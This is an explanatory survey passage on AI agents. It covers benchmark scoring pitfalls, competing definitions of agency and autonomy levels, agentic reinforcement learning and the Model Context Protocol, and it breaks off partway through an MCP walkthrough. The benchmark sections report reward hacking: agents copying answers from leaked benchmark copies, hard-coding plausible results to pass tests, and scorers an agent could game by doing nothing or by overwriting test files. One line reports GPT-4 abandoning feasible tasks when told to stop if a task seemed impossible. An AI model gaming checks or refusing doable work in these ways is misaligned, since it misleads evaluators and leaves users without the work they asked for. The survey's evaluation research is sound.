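Many people now quote scores on SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced this set in 2024 because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions, overly specific tests or complicated set-up requirements, as *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that the best score on the set had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

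### How retries can buy a higher score

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, the tries are independent, and a test tells it when it has succeeded. With up to $k$ tries, its chance of success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time in one try would succeed 83% of the time if allowed up to five tries, since $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. It would then rank above an agent that succeeds 80% of the time in one try. The weaker agent would need about 2.8 tries per task on average, but a leaderboard that lists only accuracy would not show the extra cost.

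Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, checked whether something like this explained the success of published coding agents. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, most of which come with example tests. They reran three agents with elaborate designs. Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed before it tries again, LDB debugs the program as it runs, and LATS explores several alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with GPT-4 on its own and with two very simple baselines. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times, until its program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, on later tries. They ran each system five times and averaged the results:

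| System, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best elaborate agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and did no better than a single call to GPT-4. The papers that introduced these agents had attributed their results to planning, reflection and debugging, but none had compared the agent with these simple baselines. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether such techniques help with writing code. They said the techniques might help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench. The experiment was limited in this respect because a single call already solved nine in ten of the HumanEval problems.

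The table also shows that repeated attempts are far from independent. If they were, five attempts, each with an 89.6% chance of success, would solve practically every problem, but retrying added only 2.4 percentage points. The model often fails again on a problem it has failed once, and a wrong program can pass the few example tests.

Some published scores give the agent even more help by allowing it several attempts. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on a system built for GAIA, defines Pass@N as the chance that at least one of N runs produces the right answer. The scorer can identify that run because it has the answer key, but a user with five different answers would not know which to believe. Unless it says otherwise, the report gives Pass@1, the average score for a single run. Anyone comparing GAIA scores has to check which measure each paper uses.

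The costs measured on a benchmark can also be misleading. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as accurate when given a few relevant passages (67.9%) as when given the entire book (67.8%). Using passages cost about half as much on the benchmark, which asks all the questions about a novel at once. But a reader who asked one question at a time would pay for GPT-4 to process the whole book each time, so using passages would cost less than a twentieth as much.

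### Shortcuts and results that others could not reproduce

Kapoor and colleagues also examined how STeP, WebArena's leading agent in mid-2024, had reached 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a forum user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This method fails if the site changes its address format, and it does not help on other sites. The design was reasonable for STeP's developers, who had set out to build procedures for known tasks, but a company choosing a web agent could easily have read the score as a measure of general skill.

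The usual protection against this is a held-out set of tasks that developers never see, which WebArena lacks. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. Only five had or planned one that differed enough from the public tasks. By their standard, a test of general web skills should hold out whole kinds of task, because new examples of familiar tasks would not have caught STeP. They had to guess how general some benchmarks were meant to be, so another reader might count slightly differently.

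Kapoor and colleagues also had trouble reproducing published HumanEval results. LATS reported 94.4% but scored 88.0% when they reran it. Its developers had left out four problems and, for some others, had run only part of the tests, which alone accounted for about three points. The LDB paper compared its agent with a GPT-4 baseline of 75.0%, but Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6% for GPT-4, which removes most of LDB's apparent advantage. Their use of a newer version of GPT-4 does not explain the gap, since the June 2023 version scored 86.5%. They blamed missing standards more than the developers for much of this. HumanEval was made for models that answer once, and three of its problems lack the example tests that these agents need, so each team had changed the benchmark in its own way.

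Other differences come from the environment. WebArena's forum limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts several posting tasks in a row may fail the later ones. This affected 30 of the 129 forum tasks in STeP's evaluation. On GAIA, agents read live web pages, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that the same agent may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Repeated runs would measure this variation, but they are expensive. With SWE-agent's limit of $4 per task, one full run of SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000. This expense may be why few papers on agents reported error bars.

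### Errors in the scoring

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned such complaints into a checklist. They ask whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, which they call task validity. They also ask whether the scoring program passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task, which they call outcome validity. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including WebArena, GAIA and SWE-bench. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. The largest errors they measured were in newer benchmarks:

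| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | It scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software development | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
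| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |

In τ-bench, a customer might ask to change an airline ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse, which leaves the airline's database as it was. The scorer checks the database, so an agent that never replies also passes the task. An agent that never replied scored 38% on the benchmark, while one running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

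The first two rows show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, but they don't show that any published score was inflated that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are stronger evidence of error because Zhu and colleagues got them by rechecking real programs and rerunning a real agent. Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, as in OSWorld, where 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked.

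Some criticisms of benchmarks are weak. *WebATLAS* (2025) tested its agent on WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks, and cited the 78% human success rate on the original WebArena tasks as evidence that many of them cannot be done. The human score is poor evidence for this, because mistakes by the students in the original study account for much of the shortfall.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. One type of attack makes a database pause. The benchmark had counted this attack as successful whenever "SLEEP" appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not paused. This fault alone had inflated results by 32.5%.

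### Faulty and leaked tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified accepted some incorrect fixes and rejected some correct ones. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect fixes because the tests missed important cases. The leading scores were so close that correcting this would change 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that some tests had the opposite fault and rejected correct solutions. It examined 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found this fault in at least 59.4% of that sample, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The best model at the time was failing 19%, so faulty tests may well have caused most of its remaining failures. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure progress. Question-and-answer tests become less useful in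 the same way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, levelled off near 93% because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

Leakage could also inflate scores. The human fix for every SWE-bench task was already public on GitHub when the benchmark appeared, so a model may have seen it in training. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing older and newer tasks. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones, a difference too small to suggest much memorising. This result does not cover later models, whose training data may include the newer fixes and discussions of the benchmark itself. Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection process so that others could keep adding new tasks, but fixed sets like SWE-bench Verified do not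 benefit from this.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and Stroebl's group at Princeton University called for standard evaluation in 2024, and in October 2025 they and many collaborators published a system for it, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It runs any agent on any of nine benchmarks, records the cost of each run, and keeps a full log. It spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21,730 runs with nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000.

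Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive run was also the most accurate on only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lowered it.

Researchers had a language model search the logs of three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the answers in published copies of the benchmark. On two scientific coding benchmarks, some agents passed tests by writing plausible results directly into their programs. Agents also made mistakes that would have caused serious harm outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card, which would score zero on a benchmark, the same as a harmless refusal to answer.

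The logs also revealed faults in the tests and scaffolds. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. One of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench included real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded those results.

### Why a score belongs to a model and a scaffold together

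The 2023 papers showed how much an agent's score depends on its scaffold. On GAIA's easiest questions, GPT-4 scored 30.3% with hand-picked plugins and 14.4% inside Auto-GPT. On WebArena, when the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks, and its score fell from 14.41% to 11.70%.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested this more systematically. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold designed for coding beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons that used the same model. A scaffold designed for reproducing research papers won 9 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A test that used only one of these scaffolds would have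 favoured one company's models.

Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run on these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two systems differ in both model and scaffold, so this comparison cannot show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the scaffold.

One response is to give every model the same minimal scaffold. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, runs all its models in a thin loop based on ReAct and reports their token use and costs. It avoids a heavily engineered scaffold because such a scaffold would favour the models it was tuned on. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate how well a commercial agent performs when its maker has tuned the model and scaffold to each other. Even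 a thin loop may suit some models better than others. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that results also depend on the prompt, random sampling and tool versions, and recommends that researchers disclose retries and any human help.

Most of these benchmarks test an agent working alone on a fully specified task. This can make agents look less useful than they are. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. It can also make agents look more useful than they are because, as Lee points out, real work often has unclear goals, depends on other people, and ends without agreement on whether it was done well. Researchers have since tried to get closer to real work by measuring the length of tasks agents can finish and by testing them on paid freelance projects.

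## Researchers define agents by degree, 2023–2025

From 2023, researchers working on AI governance increasingly asked how agentic a system is, instead of whether it is an agent. They wanted to work out which systems needed oversight and how much, and a yes-or-no definition was little help. The old definitions disagreed even about whether a thermostat was an agent, and a developer could make a chatbot far more consequential by giving it a single tool.

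Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treated agency as a matter of degree in February 2023, a month before the release of Auto-GPT. They avoided a binary definition because disciplines differ so much in what they mean by agency. They also wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their algorithms do, though they insisted that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, saw no clear line between "agents" and systems like GPT-4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, added a regulatory reason to distinguish degrees of agency. If the same rules cover a system that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently, they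 will probably be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

### Three lists of dimensions

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
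- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes up the notes, whereas a more agentic system finds and compiles the papers once the person names the topic. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they take to mean working for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are autonomous in this sense but lack agency in the paper's terms, because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

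Shavit and colleagues break "agenticness" into four different components:

- Goal complexity covers how hard the system's goals would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only labels each question "law" or "programming".
- Environmental complexity covers the settings in which the system can succeed. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
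- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff can handle a request that nobody has made before, while a rule-based program usually cannot.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with little human supervision. A car that drives itself in certain conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

Neither list comes with numbered levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel supplied them for four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), and adapted their autonomy scale from the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Three of the dimensions have a simple ladder:

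| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal, so not an agent | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task; people directly oversee the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks; a person must be ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
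| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy, the power to affect an environment, combines two judgements. One is how much the system can change, ranked here as constrained ($i = 1$), intermediate ($i = 2$) or comprehensive ($i = 3$). The other is where it acts, which can be a simulation ($j = 1$), a "mediated" setting in which people carry its outputs into the real world ($j = 2$), or the physical world ($j = 3$). A system that only observes scores 0. For all others, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a grid of scores that one can reproduce with

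$$E = i + j - 1$$

Complete control of a simulated world therefore scores 3, the same as a minor effect on the physical world. They describe the grid as initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting.

The grid suits robots better than software. An agent that deletes customer records from a live database needs no human go-between but moves no physical object, so neither "mediated" nor "physical" describes it well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel faced this problem in classifying Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. When it had access to tools, they placed it mainly in the mediated setting but noted that it could also affect the world more directly.

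They graded four systems in all:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

They call each row an "agentic profile" and do not add up the scores. This seems wise, because Claude and the Waymo car would have similar totals, 13 and 14, although a regulator would worry about very different things in each.

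### Where the lists agree and what they leave out

All three lists cover acting without human help and pursuing goals that take many steps. Bent matches Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact" with Shavit and colleagues' "independent execution", and "long-term planning" with "goal complexity". The match is not exact, because a system can act on the world without a human intermediary and still fail most of the time. It would then have direct impact but little *reliable* independent execution.

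They disagree most about the environment. Shavit and colleagues consider how complex it is, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how much depends on it. A program that has mastered every board game rates well on Shavit and colleagues' measure, although it can harm nobody, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo only 1 out of 5 for efficacy. Chan and colleagues have no dimension for the environment or for the range of tasks a system can do, so a narrow program that controls a power station could be rated as agentic as a general office assistant.

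Shavit and colleagues distinguish generality from agenticness, but they count the range of goals a system can pursue as part of goal complexity, so goal complexity partly covers generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality a dimension of its own, though they acknowledge that some of the definitions they reviewed don't mention it. Unlike Shavit and colleagues, they have no separate dimension for handling unexpected situations.

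None of the three has a separate dimension for memory. Bent added one called temporal coherence, along with learning and adaptation. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found the term only in Bent's paper, though other works discussed memory under different names. Kapoor and colleagues, who also favour a spectrum, count design features such as tool use and planning as signs that a system is more agentic. Those features are easier to check than behaviour, but a system can have a tool it rarely uses.

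### Five levels named for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, graded autonomy alone, which they defined as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. Graded scales of automation were not new. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues named each of their levels for the role that is left to the user. To illustrate them, they took one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools and gave it the same request at every level, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

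| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The user researches; the agent suggests searches and summarises pages |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The user edits the plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user comments on drafts |
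| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or an action needs sign-off | The agent asks for a password and confirms the format it has chosen |
| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | The user can read the logs or switch the agent off |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both levels. An L3 agent writing a report might ask what format the user wants, while an L4 agent would choose a format and ask the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that users at L4 will approve requests without reading them, which would make a nominally L4 agent close to L5 in practice.

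Some researchers treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run in the background all day without supervision, so it would have high autonomy but little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) develops this distinction into two five-level scales, one for who approves an action and one for what the available actions can affect. It puts reversibility on the agency scale, because a sent email is just as hard to recall if a person approved it.

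Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, a tester would first run it on a set of tasks without help. The agent would be rated L5 if its success rate reached a chosen threshold. If not, the tester would add the kind of help a user gives at L4, then at L3, and so on, until the agent reached the threshold.

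This procedure fits their definition poorly because it seems better at showing how much supervision an agent needs than how much it gets. Auto-GPT could run with nobody involved, which is high autonomy by design, but it often failed. The test would give it a low level because it needed a lot of help to succeed, even though the practical danger was that it would carry on without any. A harder set of tasks would also lower an agent's level with no change to its design.

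Level numbers also mean little without the name of the scale. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at L2 on a six-level scale by Mirsky, although they send email, run commands and manage files by themselves. Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to notice when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person, which these agents could not reliably do. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that never hands over control would rank higher, because its user would have less to do.

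### Scoring autonomy from the code

Running an agent to see how it behaves costs money and can do damage. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, proposed reading its orchestration code instead, meaning the part of the scaffold that runs the loop, connects the tools and decides when to consult a person. They tried this on applications built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework. They scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy, mostly by searching the code for particular settings:

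| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Pre-set tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Sealed container with limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Sealed container | Direct access to the host computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No maximum |
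| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` is `ALWAYS` | `TERMINATE`, or a mixture | `NEVER` |
| Observability | Displays or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight were in the higher category for actions, seven for environment, and seven for human oversight. None was in the higher category for observability, because all of them kept some kind of record. Most applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. If that is typical, a framework's developers have a lot of influence over how autonomous other people's agents are. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container.

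To check whether the scoring was consistent, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The overall value was 0.64, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human oversight, but only 0.30 for actions, perhaps the attribute that matters most for risk. When developers write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, no single setting shows what the agent can do.

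Code inspection misses other things too. An agent set to `ALWAYS` ask for input may still continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An agent that consults its user may direct several sub-agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, which researchers cannot determine from the settings alone. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it does not capture how the user and the agent interact. The method also requires code that the makers of most commercial agents do not publish. Its great advantage is that it is much cheaper than live tests, which would be far too expensive to run on every public project that uses a framework. If code inspection can be automated, researchers could apply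 it to all of them.

### Three systems graded

A small online shop might use three systems. The first is an email pipeline in which fixed code uses a language model to label each new message "order", "complaint" or "spam", then moves the message to the matching folder. Nobody checks the result. The second is a chat assistant that can search the web several times before it answers a question. The third is the coding agent that fixed the discount bug, now set to edit files and run commands without a person's approval.

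The grades below are judgements based on the published definitions, and another reader could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower. Cihon and colleagues designed their attributes for AutoGen, and the attributes apply only loosely here. The table omits the two that depend on where the shop runs each system and what records it keeps.

| Scheme | Dimension | Email pipeline | Chat assistant with search | Coding agent, automatic approval |
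|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | Underspecification | Low | Medium | High |
| | Directness of impact | High | Low | High |
| | Goal-directedness | Medium | Medium | High |
| | Long-term planning | None | Low | High |
| Shavit | Goal complexity | Low | Medium | High |
| | Environmental complexity | Low | Medium | High |
| | Adaptability | Low | Medium | High |
| | Independent execution | High | Low | High |
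| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy (0–5) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Efficacy (0–5) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| | Goal complexity (0–5) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Generality (0–5) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feng | User's role | L5 | L1 | L4 |
| Cihon | Actions | Middle | Middle | Higher |
| | Orchestration | Lower | Middle | Middle |
| | Human in the loop | Higher | Lower | Higher |

The coding agent ranks as the most agentic on nearly every row, but the pipeline is harder to place. It scores high on schemes that measure the absence of people and low on almost all the others. On Feng and colleagues' scale it even ranks above the coding agent, which still stops to ask for a missing password. Their description of L5 includes planning over long periods, which the pipeline never does. If that rules it out of L5, it has no level at all, since its user is clearly not an approver or a collaborator. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which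 grades chemistry systems on its own scale, avoids this problem by keeping any fixed sequence of steps at L1, however many tools it calls.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale is also ambiguous, because it depends on the share of "tasks" that a system does alone, and that share depends on how the job is defined. The pipeline scores 1 if the job is handling the shop's email, since it automates one task, but 5 if the job is only sorting, since it does all of that without oversight. Anyone who uses the scale has to define the whole job first.

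### One product at several levels

If the programmer turns off automatic approval, the coding agent has to ask before every edit and command. The model, tools and code stay the same, as do the scores for goal complexity and generality. But directness of impact and independent execution fall from high to low, and the agent drops from L4 to L2, or arguably L1. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which applies these criteria to 30 commercial agents, includes three products that ask for this kind of confirmation.

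Other products vary just as much. Staufer and colleagues rate ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research" in the same product at L3 to L5. They rate ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4, and HubSpot's business agents at L1 to L3 while a customer sets them up and at L5 once events trigger them automatically.

Researchers have also varied an agent's level of autonomy in experiments. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which an agent wrote messages on participants' behalf. The agent needed approval for every message in one condition, sent everything automatically in another, and asked only if it detected potentially sensitive information in a third. It did the same job in all three conditions, but at different points on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale.

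*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades an "allowed autonomy level", which depends on the model, the harness and the rules of the organisation using them. This is more useful to a company than a single grade for a product, but it makes agents harder to count. The number of L4 agents in use could double overnight if users changed a setting, even with no new products or users.

### Whether agency comes in degrees at all

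Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject the idea behind these scales as the "levels of autonomy" fallacy, which they find in the EU's AI Act and other frameworks. They argue that developers turn a language model into an agent by putting it in an agent loop, not by gradually removing people. In their view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one in a loop with permission to change a database is highly agentic. They say a scale based on human absence puts both models on one line and hides the change that created the risk. It also draws regulators' attention away from things they could inspect, such as which tools a developer has connected and what limits the loop has.

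The email pipeline supports them. It has no user involvement and no loop, and a scale that ranks it above a coding agent is a poor guide to which systems are agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores raise a similar doubt, since ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy although it could not act without a person.

A definition can require a loop for a system to count as an agent and still treat some agents as more agentic than others. Bent combines a threshold with degrees in this way. To qualify, a system must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment. Bent then grades qualifying systems on five dimensions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the same structure with different requirements, and describes its minimum as "a floor, not a score". Even Chan and colleagues, who avoid a binary definition, say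 that factory robots have no agency.

Loops also differ by degree. A developer can stop one after a single search, after fifty tool calls or never, and can give it access to a calculator or a company's bank account. Osmond and Jego themselves call some systems "highly agentic", and they complain that defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" would leave out Level 3 systems that already have the loop and the tools. This objection to where the line is drawn makes sense only if the scale is meaningful. Their argument is strong against using the absence of a human as the test for an agent, but much weaker against grading systems that have passed a better test.

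Researchers would still have to agree on the test. The email pipeline fails both Osmond and Jego's test and Bent's, and the coding agent passes both. The chat assistant has a loop and a tool, so Osmond and Jego would probably count it, but it changes nothing outside the conversation, so Bent probably would not. Many more people use chat assistants than coding agents, so a count of agent users depends heavily on whether chat assistants are included. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) still found no widely accepted definition.

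## Shared protocols and agents sold as products, 2024–2026

Auto-GPT, which ran an agent loop in 2023, usually failed to finish its tasks. The agents that companies sold in 2025 ran much the same loop but got far better results. By then developers had trained models to use tools over many steps, given them longer context windows, and begun to supply the scaffold along with the model. They had also started to agree on protocols, or rules for how agents connect to tools and to one another.

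### Training on whole tasks

In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sort research on tool use into prompting, supervised learning and training by reward. ReAct falls under prompting, and Toolformer, which learned from text that already contained tool calls, falls under supervised learning. In training by reward, the model attempts a task itself, and the score for that attempt determines how its behaviour changes.

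Developers had long used reinforcement learning to make chatbots' answers more helpful. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this earlier training as a problem with a single step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response $a$ and gets one score $r(a)$. An agent's action also affects what it sees next, so the quantity to maximise becomes a sum over all $T$ steps of a run:

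$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is either text or a tool call, and $R$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 point for a passing test at the end and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a five-step repair is worth 0.96 and a fifty-step repair 0.61.

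Suppose a developer uses the discount bug for training and has the model attempt it four times. Two runs pass the test and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0. The average, 0.5, serves as a baseline. REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, then makes everything the model wrote in the two successful runs more likely and everything it wrote in the other two less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution or work out which step mattered. But a pointless file search in a successful run gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug, so the method needs many runs to tell useful steps from useless ones. Developers can also add smaller rewards for partial progress.

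OpenAI used this kind of training for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model practised on hard tasks that required a browser and the programming language Python, and learned to plan a search and to backtrack when it went wrong. Some tasks had known answers, so a program could mark the model's work, according to OpenAI's safety report for the product. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the product's leads say reinforcement learning will probably be critical to the most powerful agents.

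They were promoting a product, and its benchmark results only modestly support their view. Deep research answered 67.4% of GAIA's questions in a single run, compared with 63.6% for the previous leader and about 5% for Auto-GPT in 2023, but the systems differ in model, tools and scaffold as well as training. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online and blocked several websites to keep the test fair.

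### Longer context and scaffolds from the model developers

The run that filled GPT-4's context window after 14 steps could last 398 steps in the 200,000-token window that Claude models offered by 2025. A longer window lets an agent keep a record of a failed attempt from an hour earlier, though the agent may still repeat itself.

Model developers also released their own scaffolds. OpenAI published its Agents SDK in March 2025, and Google released its Agent Development Kit in April. In September, Anthropic released the scaffold behind its coding product as the Claude Agent SDK. A company that controls both the model and the scaffold can adjust each to the other. For example, Anthropic documents a setting that keeps tool descriptions out of the context until the model searches for them. This setting works only if the model searches well.

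In 2023 LangChain had saved developers from having to write their own agent loop and extract tool calls from free text. Model developers now supplied both, which removed much of the original reason for using an independent framework. Independent frameworks increasingly competed on other features, such as letting a company change models without rewriting its agent, or pause a long run and resume it later. LangChain rebuilt its agents on LangGraph for version 1.0 in October 2025. That month, Microsoft combined AutoGen with another of its libraries and stopped adding major features to AutoGen itself.

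The frameworks still existed. Counts of dependent projects cannot be used to tell how many developers had moved to a model developer's scaffold, because the counts include projects that nobody has updated for years.

### One MCP request, step by step

Before there was a shared standard, developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of agent and tool. Ten agents and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 60. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such a standard.

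The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the user's computer or over the internet. For each server it uses, the host creates a client, a small component that handles the connection.

Suppose the programmer who fixed the discount bug now asks her coding agent which customers the shop overcharged. The shop keeps its orders in a database that has an MCP server.

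1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description in plain language, and a JSON Schema for its inputs. One of the tools is `search_orders`.
2. The host adds this description to the model's context, along with the tools from any other servers.
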